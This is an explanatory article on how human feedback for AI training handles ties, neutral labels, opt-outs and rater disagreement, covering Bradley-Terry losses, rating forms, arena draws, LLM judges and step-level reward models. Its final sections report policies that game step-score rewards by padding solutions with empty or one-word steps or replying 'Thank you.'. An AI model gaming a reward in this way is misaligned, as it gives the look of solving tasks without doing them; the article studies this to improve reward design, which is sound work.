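# Handling neutral, tied and disputed judgments in human feedback for AI training

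## How human judgments become rewards, and four kinds of unclear judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output, such as a helpful reply or a tactful refusal. People can usually still recognise the better of two replies, and a large collection of these choices gives a training program something to optimise. The method began in simulated robotics and video games and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

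Many of the judgments used in this process are unclear. A rater (a person who judges outputs) may find two replies equally good, consider a line of reasoning neither useful nor wrong, not understand the material, or give a firm answer that the next rater contradicts. Developers have to turn each of these judgments into a number for training, and they have done so in several incompatible ways.

### From a judgment to a reward

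The basic pipeline comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes a way to train simulated robots and Atari players without a hand-written score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds a pair. A neural network called the reward model learned to give higher numbers to the clips people preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy, the model that produces the behaviour, toward actions with a high predicted reward. Throughout training, the contractors also compared new clips from the improving policy. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

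*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes the version for language models in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between replies to the same prompt and fit a reward model to those preferences. In the last step, the model being trained, called the policy, generates replies, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers can also use a reward model more simply, in best-of-N sampling, where they draw N outputs and keep the one with the highest score.

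Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The difference d = r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. If the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the margin is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 0.82. To fit the rewards, developers minimise the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the rater picked B, it is −log 0.18, or 1.70. The less expected choice, B, also changes the rewards more, because the slope of the loss equals the probability the model gave to the option the rater didn't pick, which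 is 0.82 after a vote for B and 0.18 after a vote for A.

Raters sometimes make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never falls below 5%, which caps the loss from one mistaken label at about 3.0. This assumption treats every unexpected answer as an accident, but most of the unclear judgments below have other causes.

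Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces each output's reward with a constant times the log of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

### Whole answers and single steps

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives one score to a complete output. In mathematics, where answers can be checked, developers can instead train an outcome reward model without comparing solutions. This model predicts whether a solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model scores each step of the solution.

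*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared process and outcome reward models on competition-style problems. Human labelers marked each step of a model-written solution as positive, negative or neutral, in most cases stopping at the first negative one. The process reward model then gave each step a probability of being correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. Four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81, but changing one of them to 0.2 lowers it to 0.17. When the process reward model picked the best of 1,860 attempts per problem, 78.2% of its picks had the right final answer. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts each, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model. The two models had learned from different data, but the process reward model also did better in a smaller experiment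 where both used identical solutions. One reason is that faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the correct answer, and an outcome label then counts the whole solution as good.

Step scoring also lets raters judge that a step is valid but contributes nothing to the solution, a judgment that comparing two answers does not call for.

### Four situations behind one word

Unclear judgments make up a large part of the data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that raters preferred opposite replies in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, two collections in which several people judged each pair. On arena sites, where visitors vote between replies from two anonymous chatbots, roughly 30–40% of votes are draws, according to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Unclear judgments cover at least four situations that carry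 different information, though developers often label them all "noise" or "ambiguity".

In a **tie**, a rater compares two outputs and sees no difference that justifies preferring one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from a public dialogue dataset, in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset labels one of them the winner, but across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the average margin between the two was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

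A tie is evidence that two replies should receive similar rewards, and Christiano and colleagues observed that ties still help a reward model as long as they are not too common. A tie doesn't show how high those rewards should be, since the replies could both be excellent or both be useless. It also provides little information about the systems that wrote the replies. In the arena data, ties were hardly more frequent between chatbots with similar ratings, but they were 35–37% more likely than average on questions rated very easy or entirely objective, where any competent system would give much the same reply.

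Some questions have several right answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes a set of these and gives credit when the gap in scores between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. How often people would accept more than one reply is harder to see in ordinary data, because raters have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked each of three replies as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by a majority. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the larger state of Malaysia. A rater can accept two replies and still prefer one, so the share of true ties is probably lower.

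A rater gives a **neutral label** when an output or step, judged on its own, is neither good nor bad. For example, a solution might go from 5x = 6x − 14 to 6x − 14 = 5x. The new line is correct and easy to check but brings the answer no closer, so it fits the definition of "neutral" in the instructions that Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers. For whole replies, the equivalent is the middle of a rating scale, such as a 3 on Lambert's sample scale of 1 to 5, which means "acceptable, but nothing special". A neutral label places an output on an absolute scale, which a tie does not. Two neutral replies should be roughly tied, but replies can also tie because both are good or both are bad.

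**Opt-outs** occur when a rater cannot give a verdict. Someone who doesn't read Portuguese cannot rank two Portuguese translations, so their opt-out is information about the rater and the task, not the translations. Recording it as a tie would be a mistake, because one translation might be flawless and the other gibberish.

When a form doesn't let raters decline to judge, answers from raters who have no opinion look the same in the data as real judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answered questions they had no opinion on. In a 1964 study, people answered the same political questions months apart, and on several issues their answers were close to random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their feedback data, the majority verdict on harmfulness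 flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters may have weak preferences that shift with context, so this figure doesn't measure how many people could not judge, but it does suggest that a fair amount of what reward models learn from was never a settled preference.

A rater may also understand both outputs and still be unable to rank them, such as when one reply is kinder and the other more candid. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models this inner conflict separately from indifference. Slightly improving one reply can help distinguish the two, since this should settle the choice for an indifferent rater but will probably leave a conflicted rater still torn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats forced choice as a basic flaw of current alignment practice, arguing that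 it can make a fully rational chooser look less than rational. How much damage this does in practice is an empirical question that the argument alone cannot settle.

In a **contested pair**, every rater may be quite sure which reply is better, but they disagree. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some people want the detail that others find tiresome. Over 75% of the disagreements in the two datasets involved influences such as length, complexity or an underspecified request, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste more than rater error.

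A contested pair thus carries information about how a population divides. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* distinguishes this from one person's inner conflict. When one person is torn, the task is to learn how that person wants to settle the trade-off, but when people disagree with each other, somebody has to choose a fair rule for settling it. People can also disagree without having different values. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Better instructions might remove that kind of disagreement.

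### Why the standard loss has no place for them

A hard label marks one output as the winner. With hard labels, the Bradley–Terry loss takes in only a prompt, a winning output and a losing output. The two outputs' probabilities of winning add up to 1, so there is no third outcome, such as a tie.

For a tie, the rater or the developer has to invent a winner. Suppose the reward model already scores the two outputs equally, so that d = 0. The loss on the invented label is 0.69 and falls as the invented winner's margin grows, so training pushes apart two rewards that were already correct. No finite margin brings the loss to zero. If many raters choose at random on the same pair, the pushes in each direction cancel, but if the pair has only one label, nothing cancels the push. Liu and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, random choices on ties shrink the fitted margins on pairs where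 one output really is better.

Neutral labels fail for another reason. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the scale has no zero point that could mean "neither good nor bad". For example, rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 give the same loss as rewards of −3.0 and −4.5. Labeling each step separately does not solve this by itself, because the common loss for a process reward model gives each step a target of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A neutral step has to go into one of these two classes unless the developer adds a third.

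If raters can opt out of judging an item, the developer can drop it. The reward model then gets no training signal on material that raters found hard, but it will still score that material. If the form forces an answer, a rater's guess has the same weight in the loss as a considered judgment.

When raters disagree about a pair, each vote still names a winner, but the fitted reward may not reflect the disagreement. If four raters split three to one for A, majority vote labels the pair "A wins", the same label a unanimous panel would produce. If the developer keeps all four votes, the average loss is lowest where the predicted probability of A is 0.75, at a margin of 1.10, which does reflect the split. But a two–two split has its lowest loss at a margin of 0, and so, on average, do random votes from raters who saw no difference, so the fitted reward is the same for an evenly divided population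 as for an indifferent one.

A soft label, which spreads the target over both outputs, removes part of the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues already used one in 2017. Their raters could call two clips equally good, and the loss then gave each clip a weight of one half:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

This is smallest at d = 0, so a tie moves the two rewards closer together without a winner being picked at random. Their raters could also say that they were unable to compare the clips, and those pairs were left out of the database. According to Liu and colleagues, conventional preference datasets for language models instead require a winner for every pair.

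## What raters are allowed to answer

Raters can report a tie, a neutral judgment or an inability to judge only if the form lets them. Developers decide on the form before they collect any data, and they can recover a kind of judgment it left out only by asking people again. Little is public about how companies choose which answers to allow. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose developers released all their human preference data together with their collection methods.

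### Forced choice

The simplest form has two buttons, A and B. An undecided rater has to press one, and may go by length, formatting or which reply is on the left, or pick arbitrarily. The developer gets a label for every pair, in the format the Bradley–Terry loss needs. Forcing a choice can also reveal weak preferences. If 60 of 100 hesitant raters pick A, A is probably slightly better, and a tie button might have hidden this. But detecting such a preference takes many raters per pair, and most pairs have only one.

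A longer scale can still force a choice. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work on language models, running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. An even number of points leaves no midpoint, so an undecided rater has to pick 4 or 5. The developers then reduced all eight points to "A wins" or "B wins" for training.

Instructions can give raters a rule for some close calls. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors comparing clips of a simulated hopping robot to choose the one in which the robot's center moved further to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied on that, the one in which its center was higher. Rules like this make the labels more consistent, but in close cases the labels reflect the developer's rule more than the rater's own preference.

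### Buttons for "tie" and "can't tell"

Christiano and colleagues let contractors answer "tie" (the up arrow) or "can't tell" (the down arrow) instead of choosing a clip. Contractors were to use "tie" when the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" when they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a pendulum-balancing task, the researchers told them to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. If one clip showed an upright pendulum and the other showed none, contractors were to choose the clip with the upright pendulum, so an off-screen pendulum did not always justify "can't tell".

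Under the Atari instructions, contractors were to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum and to treat a clip that began after the player had already died as average play, neither good nor bad. A clip judged neutral in this way should still lose to one with good play and beat one in which the player gets killed.

A tie button lets undecided raters answer honestly, and the developer learns that the two rewards should be close. But it also attracts raters who have a faint preference or don't want to read two long replies. An opt-out keeps guesses out of the data but makes it even easier to avoid a comparison. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. Each comparison took raters about ten minutes, because they checked the claims in both answers against their references. Raters could first flag a question that made no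 sense or should not be answered, and then skip the rest of the task. Late in the project, the developers removed these flags because they felt that raters were overusing them. They paid raters by the hour, so skipping earned no extra money. Either raters found it tempting for other reasons, or many of the questions, most of which came from a Reddit forum, really were defective. Without the flags, raters had to compare answers to the defective questions too.

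The final WebGPT question had five options: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". In training, the developers merged "much better" with "better" and gave each tie a target of 50%, the same soft label that Christiano and colleagues had used.

Ties also make agreement between raters harder to measure. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a preference as half an agreement, and by that measure their labelers agreed 73% of the time. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs. They give the same answer on 60, pick opposite winners on 20, and split between a tie and a winner on the remaining 20. Their agreement is 70% if each of these mixed pairs counts as half an agreement, 60% if it counts as a disagreement, and 75% if the analyst drops the mixed pairs. Agreement figures from different projects are therefore hard to compare. For example, *TaP*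 (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data with language models, reports agreement of nearly 80% among people who judged 300 pairs with the options "A wins", "B wins" and "tie".

### Degrees of preference

Many forms ask how much better the preferred reply is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in which raters had to choose a reply and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest grade covers both a tie and an inability to judge, and raters who used it still had to choose a reply.

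Raters' choices were easier to predict when they graded their preference as stronger. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same reply as the rater on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. Guessing would match the rater 50% of the time. The raters also agreed less with each other when the replies were similar, so the lower match rates were probably not due to the reward model alone.

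Meta used the grades in training by adding a required gap m to the loss:

loss = −log σ(d − m),

where d is the reward of the chosen reply minus the reward of the other. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. With a reward margin of 1.5, a "negligibly better" pair has a loss of 0.20, while a "significantly better" pair has a loss of 1.70 and pushes the two rewards much further apart. This raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but lowered it slightly on the least clear ones, from 54.5% to 54.3%. A gentler version, with gaps from 0 to 1, did a little better on average. Both versions drove rewards toward the extremes, which Meta noted could upset the later reinforcement learning. Neither version treats "unsure" as a tie. With m = 0 the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the reward model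 still learns that the unsure rater's pick won.

The Llama 3 developers collected four grades of preference strength, merged the top two and discarded every pair with a lower grade, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Liu, Pan and colleagues object that merging grades wastes information and discarding pairs wastes samples that raters spent time on. They would rather keep all the grades and define "slightly better" as a stated percentage of people preferring the response. In their experiments, finer scales produced better reward models.

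There is a case for discarding weak preferences, because raters may not repeat them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first said "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had said "slightly better". The researchers then trained their reward model on only the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of 821 judgments. With only 75 repeated judgments, the gap could be chance. But even if the direction of weak preferences is close to random, "slightly better" still shows that the rater saw little difference. A reward model trained only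 on clear wins gets no examples of replies that should score about the same.

As models improve, a rule that discards weak preferences will remove more of the data. Over Meta's 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" answers rose sharply because raters were increasingly choosing between two good replies.

### "Both good" and "both bad"

Raters who use a tie button give the same label to two excellent replies as to two useless ones, even if they can also grade how strongly they prefer one reply over another. A pairwise loss doesn't distinguish the two pairs either, because it depends only on the difference in reward between the replies in each pair. But a developer would want the policy to repeat the excellent replies and avoid the useless ones.

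The overall level of the rewards matters when a developer uses a cutoff, for example to block replies that score too low. It doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which only ranks replies to the same prompt.

A developer can split the tie option into "both good" and "both bad", or ask about quality separately. When Meta collected safety comparisons for Llama 2, it recorded whether the replies in each pair were safe as well as which one the rater preferred. Both were safe in 47% of pairs and both unsafe in 35%, so in 82% of the data the preference alone could not show whether the replies were safe. Meta then added a second loss that trained the safety reward model to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe replies it caught at a fixed cutoff rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

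A reward model trained on comparisons still learns something about absolute quality. When Meta had three people rate single replies on a seven-point scale, replies with higher ratings also tended to get higher rewards. This is probably because one network scores the replies to all prompts, and the features that win comparisons on one prompt, such as accuracy, also appear in replies to others. The tendency holds across many replies but can fail on a pair that a rater called equally bad.

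When both replies are bad, raters can also fix one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes raters doing this to train the model to use tools such as search engines. They compared two messages from the model and, if both had major problems, edited one. The conversation then continued from the edited message. Editing takes longer than pressing "both bad", but it produces an example of a good message.

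### Rating one answer at a time

Rating each reply independently, usually from 1 to 5, distinguishes two good replies, which get 5s, from two bad ones, which get 1s. But a 3 is ambiguous, because raters give it to mediocre replies, to replies that are excellent in one respect and poor in another, and to replies they don't know how to judge. Survey researchers call the tendency to choose the middle of a scale central tendency bias. It is strongest when raters are unsure or tired, so many 3s may reflect the raters' state more than the quality of the replies. It is hard to say how common this is in feedback for language models, because developers publish little about how they collect it.

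Raters also use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater gives one reply a 3 and a lenient rater gives another a 4. The second reply looks better, though either rater alone might have preferred the first. Comparing only ratings from the same rater reduces this problem, as does rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. But with rescaling, a rater who happened to see worse replies will look strict.

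Comparisons by one person don't have this problem, which is partly why developers favor them. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, add that comparisons are easier to make and more consistent, and that analysts often treat the steps of a rating scale as equal in size, though nothing guarantees that they are.

Developers who collect ratings often turn them into pairs. In one method Lambert describes, they pair the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Replies with equal ratings never form a pair, so this method removes every tie as a side effect.

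The middle grade of a rating scale also needs a definition. In one part of the WebGPT evaluation, raters saw a single answer and rated its usefulness as very bad, bad, neutral, good or very good. The instructions defined "very bad" as worse than no answer at all and "bad" as about as helpful as no answer, so a "neutral" answer was still useful. If a developer gave "neutral" the same reward as no answer, training would not favor a mildly useful answer over none.

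### What a draw shows about two chatbots

Ties also affect the rankings of chatbots on arena sites, which usually borrow a rating system from chess, such as Elo. If chatbots A and B have ratings a and b, Elo expects A to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

and after each vote it adds K(y − E) to A's rating and subtracts it from B's. Here y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and K sets the size of the step. With ratings of 1200 and 1000, E is 0.76. If K is 32, a draw costs the stronger chatbot about 8 points and gives them to the weaker one. That makes sense if a draw is evidence of equal ability, but not if the visitor asked for the capital of France.

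Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on three public datasets: 106,000 votes on 55 text chatbots, 24,000 on 13 systems that search the web and 30,000 on 17 models that handle images. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the current ratings. They then updated the ratings, either after every vote or only after wins and losses. They did this with four rating systems: Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley–Terry. Each rating system predicted a draw when the two chatbots' chances of winning were close enough.

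Ignoring draws in the updates improved predictions, even though the votes to predict still included draws. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains were small (Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search systems, for instance, rose from 46.3% to 47.3%), but they appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen updates made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data. Predictions of the draws themselves also improved.

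To find out what leads to draws, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were unusually common only on questions rated 0, meaning very easy or entirely objective. At other ratings they were about as common as usual, except on the most subjective questions, where voters were more likely to pick a winner. Draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of votes where the two chatbots' own ratings were furthest apart.

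These results are good evidence that a tie is a poor measure of whether two systems are equally capable. Ties can still be useful for training a reward model, which scores replies rather than the systems behind them. If two chatbots both answer "Paris", a tie correctly records that the replies should get the same reward.

The results also don't fully settle what a draw means. TrueSkill, which gained least, is the only one of the four systems with a built-in margin for predicting draws (the researchers had to add one to the others), so part of the problem may be counting a draw as half a win. Tang and colleagues instead suggest that Elo gained more because it doesn't track how uncertain a rating is. Their data also put all draws in a single category, so an easy question that both chatbots get right would look the same as a hard one that both get wrong, although the hardest questions showed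 no clear excess of draws. Easiness explains only part of the pattern. If 35% of all votes are draws, a rate 37% higher on the easiest questions is about 48%, so roughly half of the votes on those questions still picked a winner.

### How often LLM judges call a tie

Developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare outputs, in place of human raters. Such a judge may not use a tie option as people do. Ocampo and colleagues gave 12 open models 13,952 pairs of short debate arguments and asked which was stronger in logic, in rhetoric and in dialectic (how well an argument helps to resolve a disagreement). The models could answer "A", "B" or "Tie". Human crowdworkers had called a tie on 14.4% of the pairs for logic, 17.6% for rhetoric and 15.6% for dialectic.

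The researchers tried three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the task, another added three worked examples (one of them a tie), and a third listed criteria and told the model to think step by step. For logic, six of the models called ties at these rates:

| Judge | Plain prompt | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Llama-8B | 21.8% | 2.1% | 34.8% |
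| Mixtral-8x7B | 33.6% | 4.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Command-R-104B | 12.4% | 28.0% | 6.0% |

Across all models and questions, the rates ranged from 0.15% to 92.06%. Little of this variation is due to chance, since repeated runs changed a model's answer in fewer than 8% of cases. The same prompt can also affect models differently. The examples nearly eliminated ties for Mistral-7B but more than doubled them for Command-R-104B.

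A lower tie rate doesn't mean that a judge has become better at seeing differences. When the examples cut Mistral-7B's ties on logic to 1.0%, it chose B in 94.6% of pairs, while people had chosen A and B about equally often. It had replaced one fixed answer with another. Llama-70B with examples agreed best with the human labels, matching 53% of them, but it called ties on less than 4% of pairs. On at least a tenth of the pairs, then, it named a winner where the crowdworker had seen none. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so some of those human ties might not have survived another opinion.

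These models were not the latest when the study appeared, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a developer who collects ties from an LLM judge should first compare its tie rate with people's on the same pairs, using the exact prompt that will produce the training data. Counting the replies that contain no verdict is also worthwhile. *TaP* reports a small number of cases in which the judge's reply did not follow the required format and no label could be extracted.

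## Neutral labels on single reasoning steps

A rater who judges one step of a solution has no second answer to compare it with, so the middle option needs its own definition. The best-known labels of this kind are in PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected them for the process reward model described earlier and released the dataset in 2023. It contains about 800,000 positive, negative and neutral labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, and many later reward models were trained on it.

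### Two definitions of "neutral"

In their main text, Lightman and colleagues describe a neutral label as a sign of ambiguity. Labelers might use it for a step that is subtly misleading, or for a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. Under the instructions summarised in their appendix, labelers instead use it for the idle steps described earlier, which are correct, reasonable and easy to check but get no closer to the answer. A step that has those three qualities and also makes progress is positive, and a step that lacks any of them is negative.

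Some steps get different labels under the two definitions. The earlier example of an equation turned around is neutral under the instructions, but it is not ambiguous. In another case, a solution might replace √(x²) with x before showing that x is positive, and x later turns out to be positive. The step does no harm here but could mislead a reader, so it is neutral under the main text. Under the instructions, a labeler could call it unreasonable and mark it negative.

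Neutral steps should also be scored differently under each definition. If they are correct but add nothing, they don't make a solution less sound, so a reward model meant to identify sound solutions should count them as positive. If they are misleading, their score should reflect the risk of error. For example, if three in ten such steps lead to an error, a fair score for one would be about 0.7, and counting it as fully positive would hide that risk. The difference matters even more when the scores are used to train a policy, because a developer might give no reward for a step that adds nothing but would want to discourage a misleading one.

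Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could decide at test time whether to count them as positive or negative. But that choice applies to all neutral labels at once, so idle steps and misleading steps have to be counted the same way.

The labelers worked from the instructions, so most neutral labels probably mark idle steps. This is hard to confirm because the quality checks focused on errors and give little evidence of how consistently labelers separated neutral steps from positive ones. In certain solutions, researchers marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect, then checked whether labelers caught them. New labelers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 such problems.

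### Solutions that got stuck

In the first phase of the project, which produced about 40,000 labels, labelers built solutions together with the model. The model proposed several versions of the next step, and the labeler marked each one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral step if none was positive. If every version was negative, the labeler could write a step instead.

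Many of these solutions got stuck. Some produced one negative step after another and needed constant help. Others kept producing neutral steps, which Lightman and colleagues wrote "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". The procedure always preferred a positive step when there was one, but it did not limit the number of consecutive neutral steps.

In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the data, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, so a neutral label no longer affected what came next and every solution had a fixed end. Labelers went through each solution in order and stopped at the first negative step. The researchers now mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since these had to contain a mistake the reward model had missed. The share of solutions with a correct final answer fell from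 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second.

The new procedure solved the labelers' problem, but the model had not become any better at avoiding idle steps.

### Three classes and four scoring rules

The reward model learned positive, neutral and negative as separate classes. It gives each step a probability for each label, and training raises the probability of the label the labeler chose. The loss depends only on that probability, so it does not place neutral halfway between positive and negative. Suppose the model gives a step 0.30 for positive, 0.68 for neutral and 0.02 for negative. The loss is −log 0.68, or 0.39, if the labeler chose neutral, and −log 0.30, or 1.20, if the labeler chose positive.

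To rank solutions, the developer has to turn these probabilities into one number, which takes two decisions. The score of a step is either the positive probability alone (neutral counts as negative) or the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities (neutral counts as positive). The score of a solution is either the product of its step scores or the lowest of them. Lightman and colleagues tried all four combinations in the best-of-1,860 test described earlier, which had 500 problems. The share of chosen solutions with the right final answer was:

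| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The gap between the best and worst rules is four problems out of 500. Even if the two rules had differed on only four problems, and the best rule had been right on all four, chance would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The direction isn't consistent either, since counting neutral as positive did better with the product and worse with the minimum.

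For a single pair of solutions, however, how neutral is counted can decide which one wins. Suppose solution A has four steps, each with probabilities of 0.90 for positive, 0.06 for neutral and 0.04 for negative. Solution B has two steps like these and two that are probably neutral, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. If neutral counts as positive, the product is 0.96⁴ = 0.849 for A and 0.96² × 0.98² = 0.885 for B, so B wins. If neutral counts as negative, the product is 0.90⁴ = 0.656 for A and 0.90² × 0.30² = 0.073 for B, so A wins. If the score is the lowest step probability instead of the product, the solutions tie at 0.96 when neutral counts as positive, and A wins by 0.90 to 0.30 when it counts as negative.

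Reversals like this one probably had little effect on the test, which graded only final answers. If A and B both end in 14, the score is the same whichever one the reward model picks. An idle step leaves the answer unchanged by definition, so this test could hardly detect whether a reward model handles idle steps well.

The method of combining step scores has also made little difference in some later tests. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared the product of the step scores with the last step's score alone as ways to choose the best of eight answers from each of four language models. The two methods' average accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point.

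All these results come from best-of-N sampling. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions never adapted to the scores. A rule that slightly overrates idle steps does limited damage when it only ranks finished solutions, but it can do much more when a policy is trained on it, because the policy can add any number of idle steps.

### When a policy learns from step scores

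Whether idle steps pay depends on how the developer combines the scores. Take solution A again and add four idle steps, each at 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02. Its score changes as follows:

| Way of combining | Neutral counts as positive | Neutral counts as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.849 → 0.783 | 0.656 → 0.005 |
| Minimum | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.30 |
| Average | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.90 → 0.60 |
| Sum | 3.84 → 7.76 | 3.60 → 4.80 |

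Whether neutral counts as positive or negative, each extra step lowers the product, because it multiplies the score by a number below 1, and raises the sum, because it adds a positive score (0.30 when neutral counts as negative). Relabeling neutral steps therefore can't fix a reward that adds up positive scores. This is a serious problem because reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards a policy collects.

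Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in practice in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics with a reward for the right answer plus the sum of its step scores. The policy learned to write more and more steps, and it ended up less accurate than when trained with the reward for right answers alone. Late in training, some steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave many of these low scores, but even a low score added to the total. In one solution, a step reading "nothing" scored 0.13, which was more than the policy would have received for stopping.

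Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta, and both made training more stable. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step score and sets any positive result to zero, so most steps score zero and only poor ones score below zero. Delta uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the scores cancel over a whole solution.

The treatment of neutral steps matters again under Clip. With a threshold of 0.9, an idle step scores 0.98 if neutral counts as positive, which is above the threshold, so it receives no penalty. If neutral counts as negative, the step scores 0.30 and receives a penalty of 0.60. A developer can thus choose between tolerating idle steps and penalising them, although a reward of zero is not always neutral in reinforcement learning, because its effect also depends on the rewards for other attempts.

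These step labels came from an automatic method with no neutral class. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used PRM800K itself to train a reward model with two classes, correct and incorrect. When they trained a policy on the sum of its scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The policy had learned to write only the opening thinking and planning steps of a solution, because those scored well and trying to solve the problem risked a mistake. After 80 updates it averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

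Cheng and colleagues then made the value of a solution depend on its worst step, using an approximation of the minimum. This policy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a policy rewarded only for right answers. After 270 updates, however, it also began to earn high rewards without solving problems, by writing replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps will follow, so it treated "Thank you." as an acceptable opening. Adding a reward for right answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%.

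Gadetsky and colleagues repeated this setup with their own reward model, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, and found the same kind of failure. One policy collapsed into empty or very short replies after about 30 updates. With a reward model trained on the same solutions but without the labels, the policy lasted about 100 updates, then began writing a single sensible step and stopping. The shorter replies in both cases fit the table above, where the minimum gives no bonus for extra steps.

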